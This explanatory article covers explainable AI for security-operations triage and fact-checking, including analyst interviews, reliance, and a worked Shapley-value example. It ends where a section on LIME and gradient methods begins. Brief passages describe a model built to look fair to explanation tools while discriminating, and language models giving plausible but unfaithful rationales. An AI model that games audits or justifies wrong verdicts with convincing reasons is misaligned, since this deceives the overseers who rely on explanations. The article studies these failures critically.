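# Explainable AI for decision support in threat intelligence and misinformation monitoring

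## The work of threat analysts and misinformation monitors

Explainable AI is the study of how to show people why a model produced a particular output, or how the model works in general. In decision support, an AI system flags, ranks or drafts material, and the person who reads the explanation then accepts, corrects or rejects the result. Security analysts, who defend an organisation's computers against intruders, now work this way, as do fact-checkers and disinformation monitors. The analysts draw on threat intelligence, which is assessed knowledge about attackers, their methods and their likely targets, compiled to support security decisions. Fact-checkers and monitors judge whether online content is true, who is behind it, and whether anyone should act on it.

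### From alert to closed ticket

Medium and large organisations usually run or hire a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors events on their systems, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or an information system, or that breaks the law or security policy. Detection software raises an alert when an event matches a rule or looks unusual, and someone then has to find out whether there is an incident behind it.

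*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months inside the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. One alert there was for a Windows computer that had made an encrypted connection to a public website that shows visitors their own internet address. The site is harmless, but the detection rule fires on it because infostealers (malware that collects passwords and similar data) use such sites to report where a victim is.

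An alert like this goes first to a tier 1 analyst, often a junior one, for triage, which is a quick first decision about whether it deserves further work. At this university, triage is typically a chain of lookups, each depending on the previous result. The analyst checks the outside address against reputation services, searches the central log system for the internal machine that contacted it, finds out which device held that internal address at the time, and looks up the device's owner. The analyst then writes a report and either closes the ticket or escalates it. This ticket was closed as benign because nothing tied the computer to any malware.

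If there had been a suspicious program on the machine, the ticket would have gone to tier 2. Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) also gives them responsibility for containment, such as cutting a machine off from the network. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and search for intruders who have not triggered an alert. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds a fourth tier for the people who manage the centre. In practice, SOCs divide the work between tiers differently.

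Threat-intelligence analysts work alongside the tiers. They collect reports and technical traces of earlier attacks, judge how reliable these are, and tell the SOC what to look for, such as infostealers' calls to address-lookup sites. They also judge who carried out an attack, which is known as attribution. Much of their output goes directly into incident response. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), from the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, 69% of SOCs named this as their main use of threat-intelligence data.

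AI systems are now used at nearly every point of this route. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) groups them by the stage at which they are used. Some discard probable false alarms before an analyst sees them, some rank the remaining alerts, and others combine related alerts into an account of one attack. Language models summarise, answer questions and draft reports throughout. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

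Practitioners are selective about which tasks they give to language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Almost all found the models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, and they rated report writing as both valuable and feasible. A majority rejected the models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. One exception was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who already had a language-model application triaging "impossible traveler" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The earliest interviews date from January 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

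The university's researchers went beyond summaries and built an agent, a language model that can call tools, to run the series of lookups and draft the closing report. The agent could read from the SOC's systems but not change them, and an analyst still signed the report. Analysts kept all or part of the draft's text in 98 of 108 tickets, but in 34 they struck out the action it recommended. Fifteen of the alerts on which the agent gave no firm verdict were about tunnels that open a private machine to the internet. Such tunnels would be alarming on many networks, but the analysts knew that students often set them up, so they closed the tickets as benign.

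The agent's draft on the infostealer alert was plainly wrong. The alert linked to a page about one known malware sample as background documentation. The agent reported that sample as if it were on the Windows computer, even though it noted in the same draft that it had found no matching activity there.

### From viral post to verdict

Misinformation monitors need more precise terms than "fake news", which covers too much. *Information Disorder*, a 2017 Council of Europe report by Wardle and Derakhshan, proposed the term "information disorder" for the whole field and divided it by falseness and intent to harm. Misinformation is false but shared without intent to harm, disinformation is false and meant to harm, and malinformation is true but used to harm, as when someone leaks a politician's private letters to ruin her.

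Suppose that two days before an election, a video spreads with a caption claiming that it shows officials burning ballots in a named town. The footage is genuine, but it is three years old and comes from another country. The person who wrote the caption did so to keep voters at home, and therefore spread disinformation. The thousands who shared the same video out of honest alarm spread misinformation. Analysts cannot tell the two apart from the post alone. They need evidence about the people who spread it, which checking the claim does not provide.

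After noticing the video, a fact-checker decides whether to spend time on it, based on how far it has spread, what harm it could do, and whether anyone can check it. The fact-checker then gathers evidence by looking for an earlier copy of the footage, working out where it was filmed, and calling the election office. An editor approves the verdict and the organisation publishes it. Signatories of the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main association, must document and source their work so that others can replicate it.

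Fact-checkers judge a post, but the platform decides whether to label it, show it to fewer people, remove it or leave it alone. For years Meta paid outside fact-checkers to rate posts, and nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active worldwide, took part in early 2025, according to Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Meta then replaced the programme in the United States with notes that users write. It has not formally ended the programme elsewhere, so who judges the ballot video for Meta depends on the country. Government monitors such as France's VIGINUM instead look for foreign interference behind a wave of posts, and usually issue a warning or a public report. Ministers, courts or the platform are then responsible for acting on it.

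Fact-checkers use AI in this workflow mostly at the evidence stage. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey answered by 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that answered the questions on AI, 53.3% had integrated it into their work and another 27.7% had tested but not adopted it. They used AI for research and information gathering (77.4%) and translation (55.5%), and much less for writing or editing (30.7%). Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role, while 5.8% expected it to lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier.

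### What the two jobs have in common

In both jobs, adversaries try to evade the detector. Several of the SOC practitioners pointed out that a model trained on old tools will miss an attacker who can write new ones. *Fighting Disinformation*, a 2023 review by Polzehl, Schmitt and colleagues, notes that makers of fake audio prefer a type of generator that they can more easily harden against new detectors. A detector's accuracy last year is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy now.

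True cases are also rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If a detector there caught every attack and wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless alerts, then out of a million alerts it would flag the 100 real ones and 9,999 false ones. Even with a detector this accurate, about 99 of every 100 flags an analyst read would be false. Someone scanning a whole platform for coordinated falsehoods has a similar problem, since most posts are of no interest.

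The right answer is often uncertain. At the university, the agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. The researchers counted one of these, the infostealer alert, as a clear error and the other six as judgement calls, most of which depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation against a suspicious traffic pattern. News is also hard to judge. Polzehl and colleagues place the truthfulness of news items on a continuum, and irony and the reader's prior beliefs complicate the judgement further.

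Both threat analysts and fact-checkers have little time. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that an enterprise faces more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. Fact-checkers are short of staff. In the network's survey, 61.7% of organisations have ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% cut staff in 2025. An explanation that takes five minutes to read is therefore only worthwhile if it saves more than five minutes elsewhere or prevents a mistake serious enough to justify the time.

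### Three distinctions about explanations

Writers often use "explainability" and "interpretability" loosely. In *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023) object to treating the words as synonyms, but both their definitions concern how well a system accounts for its decisions. An easier question is whether a person can read the model itself.

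An interpretable model is one whose actual working a person can follow. The impossible-traveller alert, for example, could run on a single rule that raises an alert if one account logs in from two places more than 1,000 kilometres apart within an hour. Anyone who has read the rule knows why it fired. Suppose instead that a neural network with millions of parameters gives the same login a suspicion score of 0.91. Nobody can read the network, so a second program estimates how much each input contributed and reports that distance mattered most, followed by the hour of the night. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed after the fact for a model people can't read. The kind that gives each input feature a share of the score is called feature attribution. Both the rule and the network can be wrong about whether there is an intruder, but a post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about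 how the network produced its score.

Explanations also differ in whether they cover a single output or the whole model. Suppose a classifier marks the caption of the ballot video as probably false. An explanation of that output might highlight the phrase "they don't want you to see this". An explanation of the whole model might show that, over a hundred thousand posts, the classifier relies mostly on the age of the posting account. A fact-checker deciding about the video needs the explanation of that output, but whoever decides whether the newsroom should keep using the classifier needs the explanation of the whole model, because they could read single explanations for weeks without noticing the pattern.

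The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility causes the most trouble. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drove the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation seems reasonable to its reader. Some of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had seen language models flag emails as phishing because of broken English. Suppose such a model also generates a rationale, a free-text justification for its verdict, that reads "the message asks for a password and links to an unfamiliar domain". An analyst would find this convincing. But if correcting only the grammar changes the verdict to "harmless", the rationale was plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation ("the English is poor") seems less reasonable but is far more useful, because it shows the analyst that the model will flag emails from honest foreign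 colleagues and pass a well-written attack.

### Reliance, and why more trust is the wrong target

A person working from a system's advice can err through overreliance, which is accepting the advice when it is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

The university SOC had a clear case of underreliance. At first the agent gave its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. They brought the agent only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then had the agent attach a screenshot of each source page, and analysts brought it 105 tickets over about the next two months. With only three tickets before the change and no control group, these figures can't establish that the screenshots caused the increase. The analysts' distrust was reasonable, because a language model can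 invent a lookup result and they could not detect this from the text alone. The screenshots gave them the provenance they had been missing, meaning the record of where a piece of evidence came from and what was done to it, but did not explain how the model reasoned.

Overreliance received the highest risk rating in almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews with practitioners, ahead of fabricated output. The interviewees blamed fatigue, time pressure, lack of expertise and habit, since people who skip a review once without consequences skip it again. They also mentioned that a model can give coherent reasons for a wrong answer, in which case an explanation makes overreliance worse. These are perceptions, and the study did not measure how often analysts accept errors, though a few interviewees admitted that they do not always check.

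Much of the literature nevertheless lists increasing trust among the goals of explanations, but greater trust can do more harm than good. For example, if a system is right on 90 alerts out of 100 and an analyst accepts 70% of its verdicts without being able to tell which are right, she accepts 63 correct verdicts and 7 wrong ones. If a reassuring explanation raises her acceptance to 90% for correct and wrong verdicts alike, she accepts 81 correct verdicts and 9 wrong ones. Underreliance falls from 27 cases to 9, but overreliance rises from 7 to 9. If the two extra errors are missed intrusions and the other 18 cases would each have taken a few minutes to recheck, she was better off without the explanation.

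Trusting automated tools too much is a worse problem when attacks are rare. If only 0.01% of the alerts in a security operations centre (SOC) were real attacks, a program that labelled every alert benign would be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Analysts who trusted it completely would almost never notice an error, but they would miss every attack.

An explanation helps if it makes people accept correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, which a questionnaire about trust cannot detect. The draft for the infostealer alert already included the useful fact that the agent had found no matching activity on the computer. Placing that fact right beside the verdict would have rightly lowered an analyst's trust in the draft.

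## Finding out what the analyst needs to know

The university's researchers discovered only after deploying their agent that analysts wanted screenshots. They could probably have found out sooner by going through one closed ticket with an analyst and asking which lookups she would repeat before signing somebody else's report. Such an interview takes about an hour, and developers can use it to learn what an explanation should contain before they choose how to compute it.

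### Whom to ask, and how

Developers should start with the people whose decisions the system will support, but these people are hard to recruit. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) advertised for professional fact-checkers on mailing lists, on social media and at an international conference. They received more than 200 bogus replies and 31 genuine ones, and conducted ten interviews.

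People who are easier to reach than the analysts themselves may do a different job. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, recruited 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 to talk about machine-learning tools. Eight did reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see what it does), but only four analysed alerts. Such a group can say much more about malware classifiers than about triage.

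The interview works best if it focuses on one recent case. Warren and colleagues asked each fact-checker to describe a claim they had checked recently, how they had searched for evidence, how they had chosen the verdict and how they would explain it. They then asked the fact-checker to imagine an AI assistant for each step, and to say what it should show and what would help them check that it was working. Even so, several attributed their verdicts to instinct and cited the evidence only when the interviewers pressed them. An interviewer who knows the case can press harder, for instance by asking which page the fact-checker opened first and what would have changed the verdict.

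The wording of the questions matters too. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, asked SOC staff about their typical workflow rather than a particular alert, and then asked which types of explanation "enhance your confidence". The second question assumes that an explanation should raise confidence. An analyst who mostly wants a reason to doubt an alert would have to reject the question to say so.

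Mink and colleagues showed participants sample explanations, which helps people who have never seen one. The samples were a list of the features that mattered most, a confidence score, a set of similar known files, and a history of the suspicious object, each adapted to the participant's work. But samples also bias answers towards what is shown, so the interviewers were right to also ask what information an ideal system would provide.

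### Turning answers into questions

A developer can't tell what to build from an answer like "I need to be able to trust it." It helps to rewrite each answer as a question the analyst would ask when deciding. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists six types of question from the literature: how, why, why-not, what-if, how-to and what-else.

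Suppose a fact-checker says she doubted the ballot video because the officials' uniforms looked foreign. For a tool that rates videos, her remark suggests the questions "which frames point to another country?" (why), "why didn't it rate the video as genuine?" (why-not) and "is there an earlier copy?" (what-else). She can also ask what-if questions to test how the tool behaves. CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021), a guide from a British research centre on security threats, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant asking what would have happened if his outgoings had been lower. A SOC analyst could similarly ask whether an alert would still have fired if the login had come at noon.

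Some of the questions analysts ask are about something other than the model. The university's analysts could not have learned from any account of the agent's reasoning that students were often behind the tunnel alerts. Mink and colleagues make the same distinction. Their participants found existing explanations helpful for understanding a model and checking whether it was correct, but also wanted context to help them understand the security event and decide what to do next. Developers therefore have to sort their list of questions, because they need an explanation method to answer those about the model but a search of the logs to answer "has this machine done this before?"

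The right answer also depends on who is asking. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021), which UK security and intelligence agencies helped to fund, relates explanation to the knowledge and experience of the parties involved. Its first guideline is that explanations should include relevant causes. For a new analyst, the relevant cause of a tunnel alert may be that a tunnel lets outsiders reach a private machine. A colleague who already knows this needs to hear that this machine doesn't belong to a student.

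Researchers working for the US Department of Defense followed this procedure for a virtual "junior analyst", a program that would sift old incident reports for cyber protection teams. These teams defend the networks that military missions depend on. In more than 20 interviews, team members and others described huge stores of data that nobody had time to analyse. An instructor at an army intelligence school explained that a senior analyst takes a junior's findings, briefs the commander and then has to answer the commander's questions.

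The planner would therefore need to ask the program why it counted one incident and left out another, why it flagged a particular attacker as a suspect, and what that attacker would probably do next. The researchers sorted these needs into data, reasoning and prediction, and listed the uncertainties separately. They then drew mock screens and discussed them with ten experts. Above all, the experts wanted to be able to correct the program, since network maps are often out of date and some incidents that look alarming happen every time a system starts up. At that stage the researchers had neither built the program nor settled on its AI methods, so they could not say whether its answers would improve planning.

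### What fact-checkers ask for

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in mid-2024. How much explanation the fact-checkers wanted depended on the stage of their work and on how serious a mistake by the tool would be for them.

The fact-checkers wanted little explanation of claim detection, the search for statements worth checking. Most had given no thought to how these tools work. A Nigerian journalist had worked out for himself that a tool for live debates picks out superlatives and sentences with figures in them, and theories like his helped the fact-checkers decide when to use a tool. A fact-checker can skip a dull claim that the tool suggests, but the newsroom may never see a claim that it overlooks. The researchers warn that claim detection can introduce bias, and the fact-checkers' lack of interest in an explanation is weak evidence that they don't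 need one.

When a tool retrieved evidence, the fact-checkers wanted to know why a document was relevant and which passage mattered, so that they could open the document and read it themselves. They look for primary sources such as court documents and official statistics, whereas automated systems mostly draw on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. They also call experts when the evidence isn't available, so if a system reported what was missing, they would know whom to call.

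The journalists and fact-checkers wanted the most explanation when a tool gave its verdict. They wanted to trace how the tool had reached it, in terms of their own work. One journalist had used a tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She credited them with openness but thought no journalist would understand the paper. She would rather have read that the tool had searched everything an account posted in the past 12 months and narrowed the results with certain keywords. A Polish fact-checker wanted timestamps and screenshots that showed where a video had been altered, partly because she could pass them on to her readers.

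They also wanted to know the reasons for any uncertainty. Tools that detect AI-generated media often give a percentage, and one participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would value a reason, for example that the data came from a scientist with several retracted papers. By contrast, when an Indian fact-checker was only half sure that something was AI-generated, a high confidence score from a tool made him surer. That is reasonable if the tool is right about as often as its percentages imply, but he can't tell whether it is from the percentage alone.

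Seven of the ten wanted to know where a tool came from, and above all what data its makers had trained it on. Those who work with African accents or languages other than English had seen tools fail on them. The age of the data also matters. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) warns that a model built on data from one point in time may not give relevant outputs later.

Replicability was the most prominent theme. All ten fact-checkers link to their sources and tools so that readers can repeat the check, and some avoid paid tools for this reason. An explanation for a fact-checker is therefore also for her readers, because she can't publish a verdict based on a score they can't reproduce.

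The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful to how the tool works. Three would accept one that was easy to follow even if the tool worked differently inside, while another worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Each view suits a different purpose. A published fact-check is a tidied version of chaotic research, and its readers lose little because each step leads to a source they can open. A tidy explanation from a model is just as useful for checking a single verdict, provided its steps also lead to sources the analyst can open. But an analyst who wants to predict how the tool will handle the next claim needs a faithful explanation.

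### What SOC staff ask for

Rastogi and colleagues collected 248 survey responses from SOC professionals and interviewed 24, of whom nine worked in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3. Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary, any match with a known sign of attack, such as a blacklisted address, and a recommended next step. Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that linked alerts from several systems into one sequence. Tier 3 analysts wanted to see inside the model, including its uncertainty and its behaviour over time, but this finding is tentative because only four of them were interviewed.

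Analysts in all tiers asked for context. One complained that a popular detection product has no information about the organisation it protects. Another wanted to know how the tool had calculated its percentage, much the same complaint as the fact-checkers had. But few mentioned using feature scores or uncertainty fields during live work, and a tier 2 analyst said she would look at the key analysis and the immediate actions first.

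The practitioners in Mink and colleagues' interviews also wanted tools to connect an alert to earlier events, and they worried that explanations could overload or mislead an analyst. They didn't always find rules easier to interpret than machine-learning models, especially when a rule was complex or somebody else had written it. A readable rule shows an analyst which condition triggered the alert, but she may not know why her predecessor chose it.

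### When a relevant explanation makes up for a weaker model

Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs if these came with an explanation that seemed relevant and included evidence. Their results offer little support for this. The closest is one analyst's remark that extra information that is 60% accurate would still save time almost 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. By contrast, most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed treated correct classification as a key factor in whether to adopt a tool, and saw false alarms as its overwhelming drawback.

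If the finding holds, it should worry whoever runs the SOC, because an explanation can seem relevant even when the verdict is wrong. The analyst's calculation also treats bad information as harmless except for the time it fails to save. If it leads her to close a ticket on a real intrusion, she may not find out for months, and until then she will think, from experience, that the tool works.

One of the paper's own sample explanations illustrates the danger. It interprets three log lines as an intruder getting in by guessing passwords, switching to the administrator account and possibly sending data out. It then matches the sequence to a numbered technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. But the log lines show one failed remote login and no successful one. They also come from a Unix-type machine, while the technique is the use of the Windows command shell. A tired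 analyst could easily accept the whole explanation because it is specific and cites evidence.

### CORTEX, a proposal for fitting explanations to roles

Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a framework to meet the different needs of the tiers. It would look up the analyst's tier, combine the alert with threat intelligence and past incidents, and show an explanation in layers. It would also record which panels each analyst opens and use that record to adjust later explanations.

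In one of their examples, a suspicious email reaches the finance department. The tier 1 analyst sees a threat score of 91 out of 100, a short summary and the advice to isolate the device. Tier 2 also gets a timeline showing that someone opened the email two minutes after it arrived and that a macro, a small program inside the attachment, ran a minute later. Tier 3 gets feature attributions and a note on the model's training data.

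This suits the stated preferences, but it has risks that the interviews can't resolve. The person advised to isolate a finance manager's computer has the least evidence. And if the system learns to leave out whatever analysts skip, one who habitually skips the evidence against an alert will see less and less of it.

The only test so far is a small comparison in which analysts triaged ten alerts using either basic explanations or CORTEX's. With CORTEX, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and reported mental workload fell by 18%. The paper doesn't report how many analysts took part or whether they made more correct decisions. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% without it, but an analyst who trusts an overconfident model would also score well on that measure.

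CORTEX also relies on a proposed curve, on which trust rises with the amount of detail and then falls once there is too much. The researchers estimated trust from what analysts said in the interviews, and they print only some of the scores. The printed scores don't support the curve, because they average 4.8 out of 10 for low detail, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, with no fall. Several analysts did say that they ignore long explanations during triage, which is a good reason to keep explanations short.

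### Preference is not performance

Interviews are good at revealing what information people lack, what words they use and who else reads their conclusions, but they can't show that an explanation leads to better decisions. People may ask for features that don't help them or dislike useful ones, such as a prompt that makes them recheck a verdict. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which free-text explanations helped lay people, but not journalists, to identify false information.

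The samples are also small, and the tools have changed. The fact-checkers who complained in 2024 that chatbots gave wrong answers about public figures were describing models that developers have since replaced. Their questions about sources and missing evidence will probably stay relevant longer than their ratings of particular products.

The table below is a starting point for a design that developers would still have to test. Most of the times listed are rough estimates because the interview studies did not time these decisions systematically. The forms of explanation follow what participants asked for, except in the first row, which adds a sample of rejected claims so that someone can notice what the tool misses.

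| Decision | Question asked | Time available | Fitting form of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker: is this claim worth checking? | Why did the tool pick this one, and what does it tend to miss? | Seconds | Highlighted words, plus an occasional sample of rejected claims |
| Fact-checker: does this source bear on the claim? | Which passage matters, and where does it come from? | Minutes | Link to the primary source with the passage marked |
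| Fact-checker and editor: what is the verdict? | What did the tool search, what did it find, and what is missing? | Hours to days | Step-by-step record with sources, timestamps and reasons for uncertainty |
| Tier 1 analyst: close or escalate? | What set off the alert, and is it normal here? | A few minutes | Two or three lines with the matching evidence, local context and next step |
| Tier 2 analyst: how far has the attack spread, and what needs containing? | How do these alerts connect? | Minutes to hours | Timeline across systems, with links to the logs |
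| Tier 3 analyst: does the detector need changing? | What drives the model's output, and on what data did its makers train it? | Days | Feature attributions, model version and record of past errors |
| Military planner: which systems should the team defend first? | Why this attacker, and what if we fix this weakness? | Short notice to a year or more | Analysis that the planner can open up, correct and rerun |

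## Choosing and computing an explanation

Once developers know what analysts ask, they have to choose an explanation method suited to those questions. The differences between methods only appear once there are numbers to compare, so descriptions without numbers can make the methods look interchangeable. For example, Rastogi and colleagues describe how eight methods would explain a log line that records one failed login by an invalid user called "admin". All eight descriptions pick out the username and seven also pick out the address, but none includes numbers.

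Suppose a model scores each login from 0 to 1 and raises an alert at 0.5 or above. It uses three features: repeated failed attempts (F), a username the organisation doesn't know (U) and an address it rarely sees (R). One invented login has all three and scores 0.90. To investigate, a developer can run the model on copies of the login in which some of the features are back to normal:

| Abnormal features | None | F | U | R | F, U | F, R | U, R | F, U, R |
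|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

### When a readable model will do

Only two of the eight combinations set off an alert, and both include F and U. The rule "raise an alert if an unknown user fails repeatedly" therefore produces the same alerts as the model, but it can't rank them. The model scores the login at 0.90 with the rare address and 0.60 without it, which helps a SOC decide which alert to investigate first.

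*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a program that learns short lists of if-then rules from past cases. Three rules about age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, most forms will contain an error.

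Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. She points out that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also thinks people can combine a readable model with outside knowledge more easily. A judge who could read COMPAS would see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Similarly, if an analyst can see that a rule on tunnels ignores who owns the machine, she knows she has to check the owner herself.

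Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more. Login records are structured data, but the text of a claim and the frames of the ballot video are not. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too.

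Her experience also comes from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance rather than network defence. An intruder who learns the login rule can evade it by spreading guesses over several days. A rule list is also readable only while it is short, and practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues complained about complex rules.

### Shapley values, the method behind SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They developed SHAP for models too complex to read. SHAP divides a model's score among its features using the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The features are the players and the score is the payoff.

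A feature's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that feature is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the features one at a time. The average is needed because the rise depends on the order. Repeated failures raise the score by 0.20 if they come first (from 0.05 to 0.25), and by 0.45 if they come just after the unknown user (from 0.15 to 0.60).

| Order | Credit to F | Credit to U | Credit to R |
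|---|---|---|---|
| F, U, R | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| F, R, U | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| U, F, R | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| U, R, F | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R, F, U | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| R, U, F | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The three averages sum to 0.85, which is the difference between the login's score of 0.90 and the 0.05 that the model gives when nothing is abnormal. The general formula for the share of feature i is

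$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, S is any group of them without i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are abnormal. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For repeated failures, the formula gives

$$\phi_F = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.25) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.65) = 0.40$$

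Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is the only method of explaining a score as a sum of shares that has three properties. The shares and the starting value add up to the score, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. This is a good argument for SHAP over an arbitrary way of dividing the score. But the proof assumes a table of scores like the one above, and there are several ways to fill in such a table. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that these ways give very different results, which they think makes the uniqueness meaningless in practice.

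### The baseline

The first choice is what to compare the login with. The example uses a baseline with no failures, a known user and a familiar address. But an analyst working through a queue in which every alert involves repeated failures may want to know why this one scores higher than the others. A better baseline for her is a login with repeated failures but nothing else wrong, which scores 0.25. The failures then get a share of zero because they are the same in both logins. The unknown user gets 0.45 and the rare address 0.20, which add up to 0.65, the difference between 0.90 and 0.25.

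Both sets of shares are correct, but an analyst who sees "repeated failures: 0" without the baseline will probably think the model ignores failures. An all-zero baseline isn't neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which being male gets a share of 0 or −10 depending only on whether the developer coded men as 0 or 1.

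They prefer to average over many baselines, usually a sample of real records. If half the sample were ordinary logins and the other half had repeated failures, the shares would be 0.20 for the failures, 0.375 for the unknown user and 0.175 for the rare address. The unknown user would then be at the top of the list. The choice of sample therefore influences the explanation, so an analyst needs to know what the sample contains.

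### Correlated features

Correlated features cause another difficulty. Suppose a model uses both the number of failed logins in the past hour and the number today. To measure what today's count contributes, SHAP software usually replaces it with values from other logins and leaves the other features unchanged. The model then has to score a login with ten failures in the past hour and none today, which is impossible. Its training data contained nothing similar, so the score may be arbitrary, but it still affects each feature's share. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a demonstration in which researchers exploited this by building a model that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones, so its explanations looked fair.

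The alternative is to draw replacements only from logins that match the features still in place. This produces conditional Shapley values, while the usual method, which ignores the match, produces marginal ones. Conditional values avoid impossible logins, but they can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues mention a mortality model that had no access to body mass index. The index still came out as important under conditional values because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

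Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant feature changes conditional shares even when the model effectively stays the same. In the login example, suppose the developer adds a column for "user has no mailbox", which is true exactly when the username is unknown. No login's score changes. But if knowing either column is as good as knowing both, the shares become about 0.45 for repeated failures, 0.17 for the rare address and 0.11 for each of the two columns about the user. The unknown-username column falls from second place to below the rare address, and the two user columns together get 0.225, down from the 0.30 that the unknown username had alone.

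Grouping such columns and giving the group one share avoids this problem, but features that only partly overlap have no obvious grouping. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for learning how the model itself works, and conditional values for learning what information it depends on, including information that reaches it indirectly. A tier 3 analyst repairing a detector mostly needs marginal values, while an auditor who suspects that a model is singling out people by nationality through the language of their posts needs conditional ones.

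### What exact computation costs

Three features have eight combinations, and each extra feature doubles the number, so 20 features have just over a million and 30 have more than a billion. Scoring every combination at a rate of a thousand a second would take about 17 minutes for 20 features and 12 days for 30. Averaging over 100 baselines would take 100 times as long. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features.

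When there are too many orders to try them all, software usually tries a random sample. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. A sampled share shown to three decimal places on a triage screen therefore looks more precise than it is.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact marginal shares can be computed efficiently for linear regression, single decision trees and groups of trees that output a number. It also proves that the problem is intractable in general for neural networks and groups of trees that vote on a category. This is a practical reason to explain a tree model's numerical score rather than its vote.

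Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that in some models, a feature relevant to the prediction has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a value above zero. It does not show that such cases are common in the detectors a SOC would buy.

### LIME and gradient methods

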